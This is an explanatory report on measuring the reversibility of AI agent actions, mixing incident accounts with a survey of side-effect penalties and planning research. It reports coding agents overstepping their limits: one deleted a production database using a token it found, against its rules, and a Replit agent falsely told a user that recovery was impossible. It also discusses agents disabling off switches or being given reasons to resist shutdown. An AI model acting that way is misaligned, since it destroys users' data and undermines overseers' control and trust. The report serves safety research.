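# Reversibility of an AI agent's actions as a measure of autonomy risk

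## What reversibility means and how it differs from severity, autonomy and task length

The reversibility of an AI agent's action is the degree to which someone can undo or compensate for what the action changed. It matters most when an agent works without a person approving each step, because a mistake then takes effect before anyone has looked at it, and the harm depends partly on what people can still do afterwards. Engineers have long designed databases so that changes can be undone. As AI agents gained access to files, payments and live infrastructure, researchers began to score the reversibility of single agent actions as one ingredient of autonomy risk, which is the expected harm from letting an agent act without step-by-step approval.

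### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. One call to Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the production data in nine seconds, along with the volume-level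 backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old.

Reports differ on whether the data was recovered. Crane wrote his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him if recovery was possible. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a nine-second deletion in spring 2026, almost certainly this one, and calls the backups unrecoverable. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* does not mention any recovery.

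Later statements from both companies contradict this. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive stepped in and "got our data restored within 30 minutes", which the chief executive confirmed. Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was back "with all their data", and that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" against hardware failure whether or not a customer sets up backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The more pessimistic reports match Crane's first post. It is therefore well supported that Railway recovered the data, although the evidence that it recovered every row is mainly Railway's own word.

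Restoring the database did not undo all of the harm. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### The basic terms

In this report, an agent is an AI system that acts through tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. Tools are the software that lets them take those actions. A travel assistant that books hotels is an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends them is not. A tool call is one action through one tool, with its arguments, such as a request to a booking service that names a room and two dates.

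The world state is everything outside the agent's own context and memory that its actions can change. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the two by writing the agent's state at time *t* as a pair (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ). *E*ₜ is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, which a developer can always roll back by cutting the text that the model receives. *W*ₜ is what the agent has changed in the external environment, where rollback works only for some actions. For the travel assistant, the world state includes the reservation, the charge on the card and the entry in the user's calendar, and deleting the conversation changes none of them.

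Actions then differ by what they do to *W*:

- A **reversible** action *a* has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹, so that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id: carrying out the action and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. Moving an entry in a private calendar from Tuesday to Wednesday is an example.
- A **compensable** action has no exact inverse, but someone can make it good at a bounded cost. A traveller can cancel a hotel room and pay the fee.
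- An **irreversible** action has an effect that nobody can restore, or make good at an acceptable cost. Emailing a passport scan to a stranger is one.

Applying these definitions requires judgement about what counts as "bounded" and "acceptable". *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts tool calls into finer classes, cautions that the existence of a refund or delete command does not show that all the consequences are bounded. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequence as well as by the command. For example, reverting a local file does not retract a software release that already contains it.

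### Reversible by whom, how, at what cost and by when

The formula for a reversible action requires only that an inverse exists. It doesn't specify who can perform the inverse, how, with what resources, or until when. Without those four details, the question "is this deletion reversible?" has no single answer.

Waghmare and Sufi therefore judge each call for a stated environment and a stated "principal", the actor whose existing authority and recovery tools count. They say exact restoration requires that a complete record of the earlier state exists, that the principal can already write that state back without another person's help, and that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. With PocketOS as the principal, the deletion met at most the first requirement. A copy existed offsite, but only Railway could restore it, and by the time it did, the rental firms had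 spent a working day operating with records missing. With Railway as the principal, the same deletion took half an hour to undo, counting only the stored data.

The recovery method mattered just as much. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deleting the same volume through the API took effect at once with no undo, until Railway changed the call after the incident. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had used the same API call on the wrong volume and asked for help on Railway's forum. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In a second thread, *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026), staff told a different customer that Railway kept no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes beyond the 48-hour window.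 These answers seem inconsistent with the disaster backups that rescued PocketOS. Perhaps the support staff did not know of those backups, or Railway did not offer them for ordinary requests. Either way, a customer who consulted Railway's documentation or staff before the call would have had to treat the deletion as irreversible, and a score given in advance should be based on the recovery that the operator can count on.

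An earlier case shows the cost and deadline of a reversal more clearly. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club, a platform for data courses, ran a command in the infrastructure tool Terraform that destroyed the production database and its automated snapshots. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written by the platform's operator under the name alexeyondata, reports that he could see no snapshot in his Amazon Web Services (AWS) console, but AWS support found one in its internal systems. To get that help, he had bought a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. The restoration took 24 hours. A full description of this deletion's reversibility would include who could undo it, what they needed, how much it cost and how long it took. If AWS had already purged its copy, the older courses' data would have been permanently lost.

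An agent's own judgment is poor evidence on any of these points. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production database and then told him that it could not be restored. In IT Brew's *How to spot rogue database behavior* (2025), a Replit executive said that the customer could have rolled the database back in a click and that the agent had hallucinated. The PocketOS agent first underestimated the damage and then overestimated it. By its own later explanation, it had guessed before acting that the deletion would affect only staging. Afterwards it called deleting a volume the most "irreversible action possible", but Railway restored the data two days later.

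Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, point out that a layer the agent could not reach saved the data in all three incidents. This suggests keeping backups where the agent cannot reach them. The incidents cannot be used to estimate a recovery rate, because three well-publicised rescues are a poor sample and the forum thread from 13 April ends without a rescue.

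### Severity

Severity is how much harm a wrong action does if nobody undoes anything. It is different from irreversibility, though the two are easy to confuse because the memorable disasters have both. An agent that deletes the only copy of a scratch file does something irreversible but trivial, while switching off a hospital's booking system is grave even though one command may reverse it. Harm at the hospital builds up until somebody gives that command, so even a perfect undo limits the damage without cancelling it. Waghmare and Sufi separate reversibility from severity because a compensable action can still hurt people before the compensation arrives.

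Kaya and colleagues come close to separating the two by experiment. They gave agents driven by small open-weight models tasks with hidden hazards in nine database systems, and counted only the losses that each system's own recovery tools could not reverse. With default settings, the systems differed more in what they let people undo than in what a mistake destroyed. Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, had no permanent loss of protected rows in 432 trials. MySQL and SQLite had permanent loss in 15%. This gap somewhat overstates the difference, because the test setup had cleared the change log from which MySQL might have rebuilt data, and because more than half of all the loss trials destroyed only a backup copy of one table. Loss also varied by model, from 3.0% to 16.8%. Still, the snapshot default alone made otherwise permanent losses recoverable,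 without making the agents more careful.

### Autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They grade it by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, in order of increasing agent autonomy. An operator directs every move, while an observer only watches. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

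Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the actions available to an agent, which depends on what its tools do and how hard a rollback is in practice. A manager's approval does not make a payment any easier to recall. Two of their example systems show that autonomy and reversibility can vary independently. In one, an official triggers every step and the agent sends out formal notifications, so autonomy is low but the actions are hard to take back. In the other, an agent scans new legislation unattended and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, so autonomy is high and there is almost nothing to undo.

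Reversibility and autonomy do interact, however. Safin and Balta note that people have less chance to correct errors as autonomy rises. For the same tool call, a 48-hour undo window protects a team that checks its agent every evening but does little for one that checks weekly.

The PocketOS incident also shows that intended and actual autonomy can differ. Crane's project rules and the editor's own instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but Railway's API did not enforce this. The user was supposed to be an approver, but he was not even an observer during the nine seconds in which the agent acted.

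### Three meanings of task length

People can confuse task length with autonomy, partly because an older definition from robotics, cited by Feng and colleagues, describes autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator "for a protracted period of time". A "long" task can also mean at least three different things when the task is an agent's.

Task length can mean human working time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this measure for its time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length can also mean agent steps, the number of tool calls or model turns the agent takes, or elapsed time from start to finish. Kaya and colleagues used both of these, limiting each trial to 15 model turns and 10 minutes. The average trial lasted 26 seconds.

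The length of a task does not determine whether its effects can be reversed. An agent that renames a function throughout a large codebase may take hundreds of steps over an hour, but version control can undo all of it with one command. The PocketOS deletion was a single step that took nine seconds, within a task that Crane called routine. Nobody has published how long the whole task would have taken an engineer, but fixing a credential mismatch in staging would probably take less than a day.

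The three meanings of task length affect reversibility differently. A task with more steps has more points at which an agent could take an irreversible one. As more time passes, recovery windows close and other people may act on the changed state. Human working time has neither effect directly. The position of an irreversible step within the task may matter more than any of the three. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that an early irreversible action restricts which corrections remain possible, so its harm includes everything that follows from it. A chatbot's wrong answer has no such effect if the reader notices the error and discards the answer.

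### Why organisations grade tasks by autonomy

Anyone who gives work to AI agents has to decide how much they may do without approval. In some fields, requiring approval at every step defeats the purpose of using agents. A cyber defence team may have only minutes to contain an intruder, and an agent that waits for approval before each action may use up that time. In AI safety research, agents can run more experiments than staff could check if they reviewed every tool call. Planners in these fields want to know how much autonomy a task needs so they can judge how much human review they would give up.

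*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes two scales for this decision, one for what an agent is technically able to do and one for how much autonomy an organisation allows it. The capability level informs the allowed level but doesn't determine it. In practice the two are often confused, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A benchmark score helps to estimate how often an agent will fail at a task, but the person granting permission also has to know what effects would remain after a failure.

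A cyber defence agent might cut a suspect laptop off from the office network, which a technician can reverse in a minute. It might also wipe a compromised server before anyone has copied its disk, which destroys the evidence of how the intruder got in. Both actions need the same autonomy, and both may take a single step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* holds that the less repairable an action is, the more checking it deserves beforehand, so it would have the organisation ask for more evidence and independent review before the agent wipes the server.

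## Measuring reversibility by which earlier states can still be reached

If an action counts as reversible only when it has an exact inverse, the measure is yes or no. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward, offers a graded measure. It comes from research on how to make agents avoid side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task does not need. For example, a reward for carrying a box across a room does not account for a vase in the robot's path, and the designer cannot list everything else the robot should leave alone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a general penalty for making states of the world unreachable.

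### States, policies and reachability

A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, including which files exist and what each contains. An action moves the environment to a new state, or to one of several states with given probabilities. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state the agent might encounter. One action, the no-op, has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

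Suppose the environment is in state *x* and someone wants it in state *s*. Let *N* be the number of steps a policy takes to get from *x* to *s*, with *N* infinite if it never arrives. The discounted reachability of *s* from *x* is

*R*(*x*; *s*) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

Here π is a policy, E is the average over chance outcomes, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. With γ = 0.99, a state one step away has reachability 0.99, a state 200 steps away has about 0.13, and a state that no policy can reach has 0. Only the steps needed to return to the earlier state count, so a long task that can be undone in a few steps still scores well.

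As γ approaches 1, distance stops mattering. The undiscounted reachability is the highest probability, under any policy, of ever getting to *s*:

*R*₁(*x*; *s*) = max over π of P(*N* < ∞)

The undiscounted reachability of the earlier state is 1 for a strictly reversible action. It is 0.9 if the best recovery procedure works nine times in ten and allows no second attempt.

The maximum covers only the agent's own policies. In the PocketOS incident, only Railway could restore the data, so the earlier state would count as reachable only if the model of the environment included a way for the agent to get Railway to restore it, such as a support request with some chance of success.

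### From one lost state to many

The simplest penalty measures how hard it is to return to one chosen state, the baseline. If *c* is the current state and *b* the baseline, the unreachability penalty is 1 − *R*(*c*; *b*). The designer multiplies it by a factor β and subtracts it from the task reward, so the agent will still do something irreversible if the task reward is large enough. For example, the agent should be willing to break eggs to make an omelette, but not to break a vase to shorten its walk slightly.

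This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. If the task requires an irreversible step, the penalty no longer discourages other irreversible actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would receive the same penalty.

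Krakovna and colleagues showed the fault in a gridworld, a small simulated floor plan on which the agent moves one square at a time. A box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it right leaves it movable, while pushing it down is slightly quicker but traps it in a corner permanently. Neither push can be exactly undone, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. Both pushes therefore received a penalty of 1, and the agent pushed the box into the corner with every baseline the researchers tried.

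Their alternative, relative reachability, compares all the states that remain within reach. For every state *s*, it takes the reachability from the baseline, subtracts the reachability from the current state, keeps the difference if it is a loss, and averages:

*d*(*c*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₛ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*c*; *s*), 0)

|*S*| is the number of states. Because of the maximum with 0, a state that has become easier to reach cannot cancel a loss elsewhere.

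As a small example, suppose a room holds two vases, and the agent can break the vases but not mend them. Each vase is either intact or broken, so there are four states. The baseline is the starting state, with both vases intact. The table shows the undiscounted reachability of each state, followed by the two penalties.

| State | From the baseline | After breaking vase 1 | After breaking both |
|---|---|---|---|
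| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Relative reachability penalty** | 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| **Unreachability penalty** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Breaking one vase leaves two of the four states reachable, and breaking both leaves one. Unlike simple unreachability, relative reachability distinguishes between these outcomes. In the box gridworld, it gave the agent a reason to push the box to the right, and the agent performed close to the best possible level.

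However, the score does not grow in proportion to the damage. Each breakage halves the set of states still within reach, so it adds half as much to the score as the one before. For any number of vases that break independently, the score after *k* breakages is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one and about 0.999 for ten. Another ninety breakages would add less than 0.001 in total. If the vases were irreplaceable database records, an agent that had destroyed ten of them would face almost no penalty for destroying more, so the earlier fault remains in a milder form.

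### Choosing the baseline

Both penalties depend on the state chosen for comparison, and a poor choice can give the agent a reason to do something harmful that it otherwise wouldn't have done.

The starting state is the obvious one to compare against, since people usually mean returning to it when they say "undo". This works when only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. The sushi can't be restored once eaten, so an agent that compares the present with the start can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this interference. An agent working on a live shop database would have a similar reason to block new orders.

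The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that state too, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. This baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, a vase on a conveyor belt will break at the end unless the agent removes it. The agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase, but it keeps being penalized afterward because the vase broke in the baseline. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

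Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced stepwise inaction to prevent this. At each step, the baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in that step alone. The agent pays for the rescue once, at the moment it earns the reward, and gains nothing by reversing it. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant in the revised version of their paper and compared all three baselines. The results for relative reachability, counting only losses, were:

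| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box | Bad incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails | Passes | Passes | Interference |
| Inaction | Passes | Fails if discounted, passes if undiscounted | Passes | Offsetting |
| Stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes | Neglect of some delayed effects |

The undiscounted version passes the vase test because lifting the vase off the belt is reversible and incurs no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset. On a scale from 0 (unsafe behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour), agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, while the failing combinations scored 0. A badly chosen baseline therefore caused harmful behaviour that had hardly occurred without a penalty.

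These results show each penalty at its best, because the experimenters tuned β separately for every penalty and gridworld. They chose the value that scored highest on a performance measure the agent could not see. Someone deploying an agent in an unfamiliar setting has no such measure for choosing β.

Stepwise inaction can also miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Researchers address this by simulating what would follow the action and what would follow a no-op if the agent did nothing further, then comparing the two futures. This fails when the task itself sets off the delayed effect. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase.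 The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty.

They therefore recommend returning to a baseline that runs from the start of the task, and preventing harmful offsetting by rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no distinct finished state, and that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. They regard offsetting as unsolved, because the available baselines either remove all of it or allow both the useful and the harmful kind. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that undoing a recent change is often right, but that reversing an old one can do severe harm if other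 people have since made decisions that rely on it.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe reference either. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent at the wheel isn't penalized for damage the crash would have caused anyway. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of spilling coffee in the car. A better default, such as following the road, requires knowledge of the task, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

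### Attainable utility and future tasks

Relative reachability counts states. Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks at goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for something the agent might later have to do. For each function *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

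penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent divides this by Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), its total ability to pursue the goals after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a factor λ, and subtracts that from its task reward. With one auxiliary reward per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the method comes close to relative reachability. A designer can choose other rewards to penalize some losses more than others.

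The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing leads to the agent being switched off, then disabling the off switch increases its ability to do almost everything, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference did not. They also noted that penalizing every difference can hold an agent back from useful improvements. Counting gains also makes the score a measure of general impact rather than reversibility, since an action can expand what the agent can do and still be easy to undo.

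Attainable utility preservation, given a perfect model of the environment, had the best outcome in all five gridworlds tested. Relative reachability, with its original inaction baseline, failed the shutdown test and an offsetting test. The comparison is weak evidence about whether it is better to measure attainable goals or reachable states, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and also penalized gains in reachability. More surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards for attainable utility preservation could be random. Five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box gridworld, perhaps because wedging a box in a corner interferes with most goals.

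Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules and an agent can disturb them just by walking past. They used one auxiliary reward, which a neural network had derived from random exploration, and compared the penalised agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the penalised agent earned 111% of the other agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. On another task, the penalty reduced side effects by only about a quarter. Raising λ far enough made the agent stop moving.

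The future-tasks approach in the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. The agent receives an extra reward for its ability to complete a possible later task:

extra reward = β · *D* · Σᵢ *F*(*i*) · E[γ^max(*N*ᵢ, *N*ᵢ′)]

*F*(*i*) is the probability of future task *i*, which consists of reaching some goal state. *N*ᵢ is the number of steps to that goal from the current state, and *N*ᵢ′ is the number from the state that the default policy would have produced. *D* is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before it. Because the reward uses the larger step count, the agent earns nothing for keeping a goal within reach if the goal would have been lost by default, so it has no reason to save the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues proved this for environments without chance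 events, where the extra reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

The older notion of reversibility is a special case of this approach in which the only future task is to return to the starting state. The experiments gave every goal state the same probability, but *F* could instead give more weight to the tasks people are likely to want.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which the agent collects coins that disappear when collected. Agents with no extra reward caused two side effects per episode with two boxes and three with three boxes. A reward for being able to return to the starting state changed neither number, because collecting the first coin made that state unreachable. The exact future-tasks reward cut side effects to zero with two boxes, but computing it with three boxes ran out of memory. A neural-network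 approximation handled three boxes and left about one side effect per episode.

### Reachability as a score for a task

A reachability score can give one number for a whole task. It compares two states, so it can compare the world after the task with the world as it would have been without the agent, however many steps the task took. Computing the score for a real task requires a list of states and a model of how actions change them.

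Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. A cloud account with a thousand files, each present or absent, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, even ignoring the files' contents. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact calculation is not tractable beyond gridworlds, and they suggest sampling representative states.

The score also depends on how detailed the model is. Breaking a vase scores 0.5 if the model only distinguishes intact from broken. If it distinguishes ten patterns of fragments, none of which can turn into another, breaking the vase leaves one of eleven states reachable, and the same accident scores 0.91. Two teams with equally sensible models could therefore report different scores for the same action, and a threshold such as "ask for approval above 0.6" would have no fixed meaning.

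Language models might write the missing models of the environment, but so far they do it unreliably. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn descriptions of simple games into formal models with states, actions and probabilities. Of 135 results, 134 ran correctly, but only 28 matched the structure of the hand-written reference. The main error was adding structure that the reference lacked. Some mismatches may be harmless, because the comparison is sensitive to how finely a model divides states, but a reachability score is sensitive to this too.

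*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests language models as simulators of software environments. The models tended to miss side effects, the secondary updates that an action triggers. When an action changed five or more fields, many models predicted no change at all. A reachability score computed from a no-change prediction would be 0 for some of the most far-reaching actions.

Weighting all states equally causes a different problem, even with a perfect model. If files are independent and nobody can recreate them, permanently deleting a junk message and permanently deleting the only signed copy of a contract both score 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues propose a weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues argue more broadly that a penalty must distinguish harmful change from neutral or beneficial change. In an environment where small causes have large effects, almost every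 action leads to a different future, so the agent either does nothing or has a penalty too weak to prevent real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences. Weights would help, but the score would then combine severity with reversibility, and a reader could not separate the two.

The basic formula also does not account for compensation. If an agent cancels a hotel room and pays a fee, it can no longer reach the state in which the room is free and the money is still in the account, and the formula treats a small fee the same as a ruinous one. Discounting accounts for how long a recovery takes but not how much it costs. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues define a softer version that gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target, with less credit for more distant states. This version could represent compensable actions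 if someone can specify the distance between "refunded minus €20" and "never charged".

Finally, the score measures what the agent can still do, which may differ from what people can still do. If an agent locks a colleague out of a shared account but keeps its own access, the score records no loss. Naiff and Goel add that gaining power can make reachability penalties ineffective, because a sufficiently powerful agent can change the world drastically and still keep its options open. Acquiring administrator rights, for example, would let a software agent reach more states and would incur no penalty if only losses were penalized.

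### Use with language-model agents

The experiments with these measures date from 2018 to 2020 and used agents trained for a single simulated world. They are best read as early demonstrations of which incentives a penalty creates. These measures have rarely been used directly with language-model agents. The closest case is the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026). It keeps attainable utility preservation's comparison with a safe default action but replaces the *Q*-values with scores from smaller models or other reviewers.

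Most work on language-model agents measures side effects in other ways. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly considered side effects when evaluating such agents, for example by running risky tool calls in an emulated environment. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts data changes that the user did not authorise. This count is much easier to obtain than reachability, but it does not measure reversibility, because it includes unauthorised edits that may be trivial to undo and omits authorised deletions that may be permanent.

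Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a precedent for their classes of tool calls, and *POLAR* (2026) searches for calls that would undo or compensate for an agent's calls. Neither approach requires listing every state. Other researchers keep the graded score but learn it from the order in which events occur, so they don't need to know the environment's rules in advance.

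## Estimating reversibility when the rules of the environment are unknown

Developers rarely have a complete model of the systems an agent will touch, so they usually have to estimate reversibility scores from experience. Even with complete rules, it can be hard to determine whether an action is reversible. Researchers have established how hard this is in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions in a formally described world.

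### When the rules are known

A planning model describes a state as a list of variables and their values. An action has preconditions, which are the values it needs to run, and effects, which are the values it sets. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) call an action reversible if some sequence of actions, a reverse plan, restores the state from before the action. They call it uniformly reversible if one reverse plan works for every state in which the action can run.

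Suppose an action sets the language of a user's account to English. Undoing it means setting the language back to German if the account was in German, or to French if it was in French. Each case has a reverse plan, but no single plan covers both, because the action overwrote the value that distinguished them. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses this as a quick test. If an action changes a variable that its preconditions do not fix, no single procedure can guarantee reversal from every state. In practice, someone has to record the old value before the action runs.

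*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms of reversibility for actions with uncertain outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if, after each possible outcome, at least one course of events leads back to the original state. It is strongly reversible if some policy guarantees the return. The guarantee assumes fairness, meaning that if the agent keeps repeating an action, each of its possible outcomes eventually occurs. A deletion is strongly reversible if the restore command sometimes times out but the agent can always try again. If a failed restore can also corrupt the only backup, the deletion is only weakly reversible.

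Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, give the worst-case difficulty of checking each form:

| Form of reversibility | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|
| Certain outcomes | PSPACE-complete |
| Weak, uniform or not | PSPACE-complete |
| Strong | EXPTIME-complete |
| Strong and uniform | EXPTIME-hard, within NEXPTIME |

For a PSPACE-complete problem, every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model. For an EXPTIME-complete problem, exponential time is provably unavoidable in the worst case. The exact difficulty of the strong uniform form is still unknown. Faber and colleagues report that limiting the search to short reverse plans that work from every state makes the problem easier, though still NP-complete. The problem is harder for templates, such as "delete file *x*" for any *x*, or a tool whose arguments haven't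 been filled in. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some reversibility questions about templates are undecidable, so no program can answer all of them.

Canonaco and colleagues also add the cost of recovery, which the basic reachability formula leaves out. An action is reversible within budget *k* if recovering from it costs at most *k*. The weak budget is the cost of the cheapest successful recovery from the outcome where that recovery is most expensive, while the strong budget is the worst-case cost of recovery. Their example is a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1, because the agent can remove it or, if the item has become unavailable, search again. After the agent places an order, getting back to a full cart costs 3 if the order has not shipped (cancel, search,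 add) and 12 if it has, so the weak budget is 12. Placing an order has no finite strong budget, because the item can keep becoming unavailable before the agent gets it back into the cart. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask for human approval before any action without an acceptable strong budget.

In a test of 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks, with complete rules for every one, 900 were found to be reversible, 158 were shown to be irreversible, and 813 (43%) remained undecided. Of the reversible actions, 383 had a finite worst-case recovery cost. For another 506, recovery was guaranteed but could loop, with no limit on its cost, though 504 of those came from a single benchmark domain. No search ran out of time. Actions remained undecided because the method considers only recovery procedures confined to the variables in the action's own preconditions.

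### Learning a reset policy

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) addresses a practical problem in robotics. A robot that learns by trial and error has to return to its starting position after each attempt, and if it has pushed an object out of reach, a person has to put it back. The paper's method trains two policies together. The forward policy learns the task, and the reset policy learns to bring the environment back to a typical starting state, receiving a high reward for states that resemble one.

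Training the reset policy also produces a value function, *Q*ᵣₑₛₑₜ(*s*, *a*), which predicts the reset reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this value is the probability that the reset will succeed. Before each forward action, the algorithm checks the value, and if it is below a threshold, *Q*ₘᵢₙ, the algorithm cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. The agent asks for a manual reset only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row.

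The method reduced manual resets in simulation. In a gridworld with squares that the agent could enter but not leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck reached the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets, although it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as in ordinary training, and it finished with a higher reward because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom. The value function had to combine several neural networks, because with only one the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

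Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. They also treat all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. A low value can also mean that recovery is possible but the reset policy has not yet learned how to do it.

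The method is hard to apply to office work for two reasons. First, it measures whether the agent can return to the start of the task, so an action taken after three hours of useful edits can count as safe because the agent could still discard all the work. Second, it assumes that the agent can reset from at least one of the task's best outcomes. A task such as sending an invoice violates this assumption because sending it is irreversible.

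### Learning which event comes first

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) estimates reversibility from the order of events instead of using a reset policy. If an agent's recordings always show an intact vase before a broken one, the change between them is probably irreversible. This method needs no rewards or human labels because the recordings already contain the order.

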